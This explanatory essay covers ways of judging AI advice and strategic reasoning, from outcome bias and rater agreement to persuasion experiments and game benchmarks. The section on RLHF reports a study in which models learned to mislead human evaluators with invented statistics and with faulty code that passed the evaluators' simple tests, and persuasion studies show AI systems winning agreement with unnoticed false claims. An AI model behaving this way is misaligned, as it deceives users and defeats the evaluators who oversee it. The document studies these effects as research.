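# How to judge whether an AI system's judgement is good: measuring strategic reasoning and the quality of advice

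## What makes a judgement or a piece of advice good?

A judgement is the choice of a belief or a course of action when the evidence does not dictate one answer. People and organisations now ask large language models for judgements about money, health, business, policy and research. These are harder to evaluate than answers to arithmetic problems because often nobody can check them right away. Researchers have tried games, business simulations, forecasting questions, expert ratings and trials with people who take the advice. All of these methods depend on some view of what a good judgement is, and psychologists and strategy scholars worked out much of that view before language models existed.

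Suppose a firm of twelve people makes bicycle lights and has $250,000 in the bank. Its owner asks an AI system whether to spend $100,000 on a new product, a rear light with radar that warns the rider of approaching cars.

If the owner also asks what a five-year loan of $100,000 at 8% interest would cost each month, there is one right answer, about $2,028, which a spreadsheet can confirm. If she asks what colour the casing should be, the answer may be a matter of taste. Whether to fund the light is a judgement. Character Lab's *Judgment Endnotes* define judgements as questions whose correct answer is unknown, but where one can reasonably expect that a correct answer exists and that qualified people will disagree only within limits. The first condition separates judgements from matters of fact, and the other two separate them from matters of opinion.

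In practice those limits can be wide. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* recounts a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this noise, meaning variability in judgements that ought to be identical. It differs from bias, which is an error that many judges make in the same direction. Both matter when grading an AI system. If the system's view of the radar light differs from one consultant's, a second consultant might have differed from the first by just as much.

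### What makes a decision strategic

The owner is also asking about a strategic decision, one that commits resources, is hard to reverse, and is made under uncertainty with late and noisy feedback. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) lists five features from earlier scholarship that make such decisions unusually difficult, and the decision about the radar light has all five.

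The choice is complex and linked to other choices. The stakes are high because the project would take two-fifths of the firm's cash. The commitment runs over several periods and is only partly reversible, since the firm could sell leftover stock but not recover what it spent on moulds and engineering. Feedback will be late and affected by chance, because the first full season of sales may be a year and a half away and a wet spring could depress them however good the product is. The firm also has no clear precedent, as it has never sold anything with a radar in it.

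In *Special Issue Introduction*, Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018) divide interdependence into three parts. A strategic decision depends on other decisions the firm is making now (the radar light would take the only electronics engineer away from the existing range), on the decisions of other actors (a larger rival may copy the light or cut its prices), and on decisions at other times (the choice of a radar chip this year constrains next year's model). On this view, seniority and importance do not determine whether a decision is strategic. Hiring is usually a routine function, but Leiblein and colleagues say it becomes strategic when it is irreversible, uncertain and entangled with the firm's other activities and with what rivals do. Some private decisions, such as moving abroad for a job, come close to fitting the same description.

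Harvard Business Review (2013) sorts decisions by whether the decision maker can influence the outcome and whether success means outperforming rivals. A person choosing an investment fund can't influence its return and doesn't need to beat anyone. The owner of the lighting firm, however, can still change the price, the design or the sales effort after the launch. This makes the advice harder to judge later, because a good launch plan carried out badly may produce the same sales as a bad plan rescued by hard work.

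### Good decisions and bad luck

Suppose the firm spends $100,000 on the radar light. It gets that money back and earns another $100,000 if the project succeeds, and loses the $100,000 if it fails. The project therefore breaks even on average at a 50% chance of success. If the true chance is 70%, the expected gain is 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $100,000, or $40,000, and a firm that can survive the loss should go ahead, even though the project has a 30% chance of failing.

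One failure is therefore weak evidence that the adviser was a poor one. Suppose the owner thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning that 70% of the recommended projects succeed, or useless, meaning that half of them do. After one failure, the probability that the adviser is good falls from 50% to 37.5%. After one success, it rises to about 58%. Even after ten projects, which is more than many small firms will ever launch, the owner could still misjudge the adviser. A useless adviser would have seven or more successes about 17% of the time, and a good one would have five or fewer about 15% of the time.

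Outcome scoring grades a decision by what happened afterwards, while process scoring grades it by the reasoning and information behind it when it was made. Decision analysts have long insisted on the difference. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes one of them, Ward Edwards, who held that a decision is a bet and that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

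Baron and Hershey tested whether people outside the profession respect that distinction. In their first experiment, twenty students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched pairs of medical cases, the gap was 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings were still higher after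 good outcomes.

Baron and Hershey also used money gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, which ruled out the explanation that the students had credited the physician with private knowledge of the patient. In one case, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he declined it. Participants rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid out.

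The last experiment bears most directly on whom people choose as an adviser. Students in a class on decision making imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. In one condition, the classmate drew first from a mystery deck, with an unknown mix of red and black cards, and then from an ordinary deck, which was half red and half black. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. When both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the losing classmate had reasoned better, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch decks. The winning classmate also switched, even though drawing a red card was a reason to stay.

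Baron and Hershey used the term outcome bias for letting a decision's result affect how people judge its quality, even when the result is irrelevant to that quality. Their samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated their first experiment with 692 online participants and a plan registered in advance, and found the effect again. The replication did not use the original design, in which every participant saw both versions of a case.

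Outcomes can still be useful evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two proper ways to use them. An outcome can indicate what the decision maker knew when the evaluator has no better way to find out, and people can learn the real odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. The first use is less helpful when the evaluator already has the decision maker's information. Someone grading an AI system has some of that information, because they can read the request and everything the system received with it, but not what the system learned in training.

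Process scoring is also used outside research. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) tells supervisors to consider what an officer knew when making a decision before they give feedback on it, and to ask how the officer reached it. However, a grader who knows the outcome tends to think it was more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias), so the grader should preferably not know it. The grader also has to recognise good reasoning, and a written rationale can be more orderly than the process that produced the recommendation.

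### When experience deserves trust

If results are slow and reasoning is hard to grade, the owner might ask someone experienced. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting such a person's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the flaws of intuitive judgement and Klein had spent his studying professionals who are good at it.

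Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. They could not at first explain how, but careful interviews identified the cues they used, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already be reflected in it. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed highly educated specialists and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker meets the condition because good play reliably improves a player's chances, even though the player may lose any single hand.

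Product launches fall in the middle, and the owner has made perhaps four of them. Neither her own confidence nor an adviser's will help her much. Kahneman and Klein found that people are often confident in a judgement when the information behind it is consistent, even if that information is weak. They add that skill is usually uneven. For example, a financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed commercially but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

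Kahneman and Klein's conditions were written for people and apply to language models only by analogy. A model has been trained on accounts of far more launches than any owner could experience. But accounts are a poor substitute for feedback, and Kahneman and Klein complain of a genre of business writing that celebrates leaders for bold hunches that owed more to luck than to genius. They also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in only 8, largely because a formula applies weak cues in the same way every time. A language model would have that advantage only if its answers were similarly consistent.

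### From a correct judgement to good advice

An AI system that has correctly estimated the chance of success at 70% can still advise the owner badly. Good advice needs a sound judgement, but it must also fit the person's aims and situation, be honest about uncertainty, rest on the right questions and come in a form the person can act on.

Fit comes first because it can reverse the recommendation. If the firm has $250,000 in the bank, it survives a failed launch. If it has $110,000, a failed launch leaves $10,000, perhaps a week or two of wages, so the same bet with a 70% chance of success carries a 30% chance of closing the firm. An owner who means to sell the firm next year may also want something different from one who means to leave it to her daughter.

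The owner may not have mentioned any of this, so the adviser has to ask. Some of the most useful questions are about options the request left out, such as a trial run. If a trial could show for certain whether the light will sell, the firm would launch only in the seven cases out of ten where it succeeds. Its expected gain would be $70,000 before the cost of the trial, compared with $40,000 for launching without one, so the owner should be willing to pay up to $30,000 for the trial. Real trials reveal less and are worth less, but one may still be the best choice, and an adviser who answers only "fund it" or "don't" would miss it.

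An adviser who is honest about uncertainty gives the 70% chance of success and states what it depends on, for instance that no large rival releases a similar light before the spring. If the adviser said only "This will succeed", the owner would do the same thing today but would have no idea how much to stake or when to reconsider. She will also find a first step, a budget and a sales figure below which to stop more useful than an essay on twenty considerations. These demands sometimes conflict, because each added caveat makes the advice more honest but a little harder to use.

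They also affect what a test can detect. A test that scores only the final recommendation will miss most of them, and a test that supplies every relevant fact in the question cannot show whether the system would have asked for missing facts.

### What an answer can be scored against

An answer key is whatever a grader scores a response against. For the loan payment it is a calculation, and for a theorem it is a proof. For judgements there are five main candidates:

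- Outcomes: the grader waits, and compares the recommendation or forecast with what happened.
- Experts: people with standing in the field rate the response, or supply the answer that they would have given.
- Rubrics: the grader marks the response against a written list of criteria, often weighted.
- Logical consistency: the grader checks whether a system's answers fit together, for example whether its probabilities that the light will succeed and that it will fail add up to 100%.
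- Other models: a language model, in this role called an AI judge, grades the output of a model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let people compare systems. Allen and McDonald say benchmarks have spurred progress in fields such as coding by giving developers a target. They propose to do the same for strategy by using teaching simulations as benchmarks, starting with Back Bay Battery.

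When the answer key is a forecastable outcome, graders can measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the products to which a calibrated adviser gives a 70% chance of success will succeed. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, depends partly on calibration. But a calibrated adviser isn't necessarily useful. If four in ten launches succeed across the industry, an adviser who says "40%" about every product is perfectly calibrated but can't help the owner choose between two of them.

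When people do the grading, the first check is inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent graders' scores of the same item match. Agreement among the sentencing judges would be low. When agreement is low, a system's score depends heavily on who graded it. Even if agreement is high, the graders may all share a bias. The choice of graders also matters. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study professionals at work most often identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. This is reasonable for fire captains, whose colleagues can see how far a fire spread, but less reasonable for advisers whose clients learn the result years later, if at all.

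Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and a test can lack it even when all its graders agree. For example, a rubric might give the reply to the lighting firm one point each for mentioning competitors, cash flow, regulation and the risk of delay. Any two graders would give nearly the same marks, but a long reply that mentioned all four would get full marks even if the owner should not follow its recommendation.

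## Can readers tell sound advice from advice that only sounds sound?

The easiest way to grade advice is to ask its readers to rate it. The owner of the lighting firm could rate the reply about the radar light, as could a panel of other business owners. Developers collect many such ratings to compare and train models. But ratings measure quality only if readers prefer sound advice to unsound advice. To test whether they do, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on how the text reads, such as a known solution, the results of an experiment or a check by specialists. In several studies that used such a standard, readers gave high ratings to answers that failed to meet it.

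### Better write-ups of a wrong answer

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. An online summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), gives results for two kinds of task. In the first, consultants developed a new product and planned its launch. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

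The other task was a business case that the researchers designed to be too hard for GPT-4. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with material from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the right recommendation. In the two groups with GPT-4, only 60.0% and 70.6% did, an average drop of 19 percentage points. Yet graders gave higher marks to the write-ups produced with GPT-4.

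The researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the drop does not show how often the model misled consultants in ordinary work. The experiment is also old for this field. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026), *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper appeared. Newer models may well solve the case, but the persuasion experiments described below, which used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, suggest that readers often don't notice when a newer model makes a mistake.

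Other evaluators have also preferred business writing by models. Allen and McDonald cite one study in which evaluators preferred business plans edited by GPT-3.5 to human versions, by a modest 0.14 standard deviations, and another in which judges rated AI-generated business ideas above people's. They object that most such studies use a single narrow task that leaves out much of what makes a decision strategic. In their own simulation, which scores a strategy by the revenue and profit it produces, frontier models from later in 2025 did worse than some earlier models and worse than the average MBA student.

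### Research ideas before and after the work

Some research ideas can be tested in months, while a business plan can take years. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts rated ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a researcher or an AI system had written them, and gave the AI system's ideas higher average scores. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested how well such ideas worked in practice.

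They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea within a topic the researcher had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 expert reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

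| Mean score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers scored the AI ideas 1.17 points higher than the experts' ideas on how well they expected them to work. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 0.66 points lower. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their initial lead, but it does not establish that they were worse, because the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The first scores also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed more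 exciting at first tended to end up with lower scores for excitement.

Careless execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave the two groups of projects almost the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although the people working on AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 on average, compared with 113). Si and colleagues also did not select the ideas with the highest first scores, which would probably have fallen anyway.

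### Medical and legal answers read by the public

Most people who ask for advice know much less about the subject than these reviewers did. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied such readers. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from the public that physicians had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians then checked whether the model's answers were accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no" for each. The researchers classed 44% of the answers as low in accuracy.

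In the main experiment of *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), 96 members of the public each read ten medical questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who had written it. They judged 81% of the doctors' answers to be valid, 95% of the model's high-accuracy answers and 87% of its low-accuracy answers. Readers therefore distinguished the model's better answers from its worse ones only slightly, and they were about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors'.

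The physicians' check also has weaknesses. An answer could be classed as low-accuracy because three of the four physicians had chosen "maybe", so many of these answers may have been doubtful but not wrong. The physicians also appear to have known that a model had written the answers. Physicians who knew the source marked the model down, but six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' and the model's.

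The doctors' writing also put their answers at a disadvantage. They had typed the answers for a public forum, and one reply about taping fingers contains several spelling mistakes. Readers rated their own understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the model's low-accuracy answers. Clearer writing probably accounts for some of the trust readers placed in the model.

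Readers showed a similar preference when the advice was legal. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, put 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law to ChatGPT-4o and to three British lawyers, one for each field. Readers then rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9. Fifty readers who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new readers, the gap was smaller, at 7.08 to 6.82. Another 50 readers, who knew the source, showed no significant preference.

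Schneiders and colleagues measured which advice readers preferred but did not check its accuracy, so their results cannot show whether readers were wrong to prefer it. One pair of answers shows how hard it would be for readers to judge accuracy themselves. A questioner wrote that his father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what this law forbids. The lawyer took the notice to refer to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, explained that it covers breaches of traffic orders on particular roads, and mentioned a fine of up to £1,000. A reader who had never heard of either law could not easily tell that the lawyer had examined the name in the question and ChatGPT had simply accepted it.

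### Why fluent writing misleads

Readers could once reasonably judge advice partly by its style, because fluency, length, confidence and structure were evidence, though not proof, of effort and knowledge. A long, well-organised and confident report on the market for bicycle lights would have taken someone days to write, and a writer who knew little about the subject would have struggled to hide it.

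Suppose half the reports the owner receives are sound, and 80% of the sound reports are well written but only 20% of the unsound ones are. A well-written report then has an 80% chance of being sound. Now suppose every adviser uses a language model to write the report, so every report is well written. A well-written report then has only a 50% chance of being sound. If the owner still judges reports by how well they are written, she will feel 80% sure that each one is sound.

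Style can stop being useful evidence of sound advice, and training can add to the problem by selecting for errors that readers miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose between them. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Training discourages the errors that raters catch, but a wrong answer that gets past them scores as well as a right one, and a convincing wrong answer scores better than a clumsy one. One known weakness is that raters tend to approve flawed answers that are long, assertive or sycophantic (telling users what they seem to want to hear). Using AI judges instead would not remove the problem, because they too can overrate weak arguments written by models.

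Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They used two models that were small for the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between the right answer and a wrong one written to look as good, and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. They trained both models on signals that imitated human approval, then had people evaluate answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the answers about passages had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it.

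Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the training signal, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. On the passage questions, the share of these wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the training signal came from ratings of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it came from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training on ratings of similar arguments, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers, right and wrong, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

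The wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The training signal had encouraged this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

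They also trained models for correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often, which suggests that using approval as the target caused the problem. The experiment used small models, so it shows how the effect can arise but not how large it is in current systems.

### Measuring persuasion separately from truth

If people can approve a wrong answer, researchers can measure how persuasive a system is without measuring whether it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. The preprint, first released in June 2026 and later revised, comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

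Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for the statement, and rated it again. The researchers chose the ten statements in advance, so persuaders had to defend the position whatever the evidence for it. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised agreement by 8.3 points. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

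Hackenburg and colleagues then used an automated system to extract the factual claims from the conversations and check them against web searches. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems' messages to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' own, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

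Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. Participants hardly noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Mistakes by the automated checker would also weaken that correlation, but participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

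These results suggest that emphasis and length don't fully explain why style misleads readers. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for this did not reduce their advantage. The number of claims also mattered more than the number of words. Length was not what attracted readers to ChatGPT's answers in the legal study either, since those averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170. A reader who has learned to distrust boastful or long-winded advice may therefore still accept a dense series of specific claims.

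Methods that make a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and different prompts by as much as 27%, and where these methods increased persuasiveness, they reduced accuracy. Persuasive models are not always inaccurate, however. In the 2026 experiments, some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

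Political persuasion differs from advice, since none of the participants had asked for help with a decision. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring for the owner of the lighting firm, who could commit her $100,000 within a week of reading the advice.

### When readers do catch the errors

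Readers can work out some right answers for themselves. Of the consultants who worked through the business case's spreadsheet and interviews without GPT-4, 84.5% solved it. The answer key for the passage questions that Wen and colleagues used also came from people, who settled the right answers in groups of three to five with no time limit.

Lack of time may explain much of the difference. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take an ordinary reader about fifteen minutes, but the evaluators had only three. They could only search the source for the lines that the model's argument relied on, and the model sometimes quoted selectively. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so their experiment does not show how many of the misleading arguments would still have persuaded evaluators who had time to read carefully.

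Paying evaluators more for correct verdicts did not make up for their lack of time. Those judging the passage questions earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and those judging programs earned between $1 and $9 depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones, but they still made more mistakes.

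Knowing the subject helps somewhat. The physicians doubted many of the medical answers that the public accepted, although knowing the source may have influenced them. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is real but small, and it concerns how far people changed their minds, not whether they spotted false claims.

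Experts judged best when they could inspect something besides the argument. Reviewers with similar qualifications scored the research ideas before and after the experiments. Those who had the code and results considered more aspects of each project and found weaknesses in the AI ideas that the earlier reviewers had overlooked. This check cost nearly $2,900 per idea, not counting computing: $20 an hour for 103 hours, a $600 bonus and about four reviews at $50 each. The owner's equivalent would be a trial of the radar light, which she would have to pay for before she knew whether the advice was good.

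## What do games show about strategic reasoning?

A game shows who chose better without anyone having to read the players' explanations. A model that plays chess badly loses, however well it describes its plan. The rules are fixed, a program can keep the score, and researchers can run thousands of games. Games also stay useful for longer than a fixed set of questions, because the opponents improve too. A fixed set can't distinguish between models once they all answer every question correctly.

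Different games require different skills. In a matrix game, each player chooses once from a short list of actions, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. Players have to anticipate each other's choices. Chess players see the whole board and have to plan many moves ahead. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so they estimate probabilities and draw conclusions from bets. Negotiation games such as Diplomacy add promises and betrayal, and war games add terrain, troops and a partly hidden enemy.

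### Why the equilibrium answer can lose

Suppose several people each guess a number between 0 and 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. A player who thinks the others will guess at random should expect an average of about 50 and guess 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess 22. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player ignores what the others are thinking, and a player at each higher level chooses the best reply to players one level below. Here the level-k guess is 50 × (2/3)^k, which gives 50, 33, 22, 15 and continues towards 0.

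Everyone guessing 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The target is then 0, and any other guess is further away. If everyone guessed 30, the target would be 20, and each player would do better by guessing lower.

But 0 is a poor guess against people who stop after a step or two. Suppose three players guess 50, three guess 33 and three guess 22. If a tenth guesses 0, the average is 31.5 and the target is 21, so the players who guessed 22 win. A guess of 22.5 would have hit the target exactly. Jia, Yuan and colleagues point out in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* that real people often depart from equilibrium, for example by bidding too much in auctions. A good strategist therefore has to predict what the other players will actually do.

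Some models seem to make this distinction. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had models play a racing game in which each player has seven horses of different speeds. Each round, both players race a horse they have not yet used, and the faster horse wins the point. Choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy, which breaks even on average against any opponent but never does better. Yang gave the models a random pick each round, which they could use or ignore. When the instructions explained that random choice was the equilibrium, the stronger models tended to follow the random picks against each other. Against weaker, more predictable models, they ignored the picks and exploited the patterns in their opponents' play. A test that scored only closeness to equilibrium would have given them a lower score for this, although it was the better strategy. Each pair of models played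 only ten tournaments, so the evidence is thin.

### Estimating how many steps ahead a model reasons

Jia and colleagues wanted a measure that does not treat equilibrium play as the right answer. They gave 13 matrix games to 22 models, presented each game 30 times, and estimated the average depth of reasoning that best explained each model's choices.

Their method assumes that a player's level varies from one trial to the next around an average, τ (tau), and that a player at level k expects opponents to be at a mixture of lower levels. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(γkU), where U is the action's expected payoff and γ (gamma) measures how consistently the player favours higher payoffs. At level 0, every action is equally likely. As k or γ rises, the player comes to choose the action with the highest expected payoff almost every time. The researchers then looked for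 the values of τ and γ that made the observed choices most likely.

Three reasoning models did best. OpenAI's o3-mini came first or joint first in seven games, its o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. But their results varied widely between games. DeepSeek-R1 had an estimated reasoning depth of 4.2 in one cooperation game and 0.08 in the basic competitive game. OpenAI's o1 reached 4.7 in that competitive game but only 0.14 in the basic game that mixed cooperation with conflict. Longer written reasoning did not reliably lead to better choices. The identity that researchers assigned to a model also affected results. GPT-4o, for example, reasoned more deeply when given a female identity.

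A model can reason deeply and still get a low estimate. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so it is the best choice at every level above 0. A model that usually cooperates will therefore get an estimate near 0, as if it had chosen without thinking, even if it cooperated to get the best joint result. The estimate is valid only if the model is trying to maximise only its own points.

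### Ratings depend on the opponents

In longer games, researchers usually compare models by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^−0.5), or about 0.76. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the constant is 32, the favourite in this example gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

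The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, runs tournaments between language models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports their chess results, in which the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, is set at 0 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 1325. Without DeepSeek, the next weakest model, at 122, would have been set at 0, and Gemini's rating would have fallen to about 1203 even though its chess was the same.

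Changing the pool of opponents can also change the ranking. Suppose model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so all three have the same rating. If a near-copy of C joins, B's rating rises because B always beats it, and A's falls because A always loses to it. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the Elo ratings chatbots get from users' comparisons are similarly sensitive to redundant data.

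One remedy is to test every model against the same opponents. In *BotzoneBench*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) built ladders of conventional game-playing programs for eight games. The program at the lowest level chooses legal moves at random, and the program at each higher level typically wins 70% to 90% of its games against the one below. A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decisive games at its current level. Fixed opponents also save work, because each new model plays only the programs on the ladder. In a tournament where every model plays every other, ten models need 45 pairings and an eleventh adds ten more.

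A ladder of increasingly strong opponents measures models well only if its levels match the models' range of skill. In BotzoneBench's chess games, four of the five flagship models won no games against the first level above random play, so the results barely distinguished them. The poker ladder had too few strong programs, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached the top.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Early results were poor. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning puzzles, board games, the cooperative card game Hanabi and Diplomacy. Of the models highlighted in the paper, o1 was the best planner, solving 58.6% of the planning problems, compared with 8.8% for GPT-4o. But o1 lost every game of chess and Connect Four to specialised programs, and it lost 30% of its games of tic-tac-toe, which a careful player never has to lose. In Hanabi, where players see everyone's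 cards but their own, it scored about 16 out of 25 with one partner and 14 with four.

SPIN-Bench also used the specialised programs to grade individual moves. About 46% of o1's chess moves were among the program's top three choices, although o1 lost every game. This kind of process scoring is rarely possible for business advice, because no program can list the three best options for the lighting firm's owner.

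Game Arena covers the leading models of February 2026. In chess, each pair played 40 games. In two-player poker, each pair played 20,000 hands, and the models played every deal twice with the cards swapped, so that neither side benefited from better cards. The third game was Werewolf, in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion. Game Arena ran more than 31,000 Werewolf games and separated each model's skill from the luck of getting an easy role.

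| Rank in Game Arena | Chess (11 models) | Poker (10 models) | Werewolf (8 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

No model was best at every game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, partly because it gave up too many hands before the shared cards appeared. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent at poker, winning an average of 47 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. The poker ranking also depends on what the researchers count. Grok 4 won heavily against weak players and came third by chips won, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

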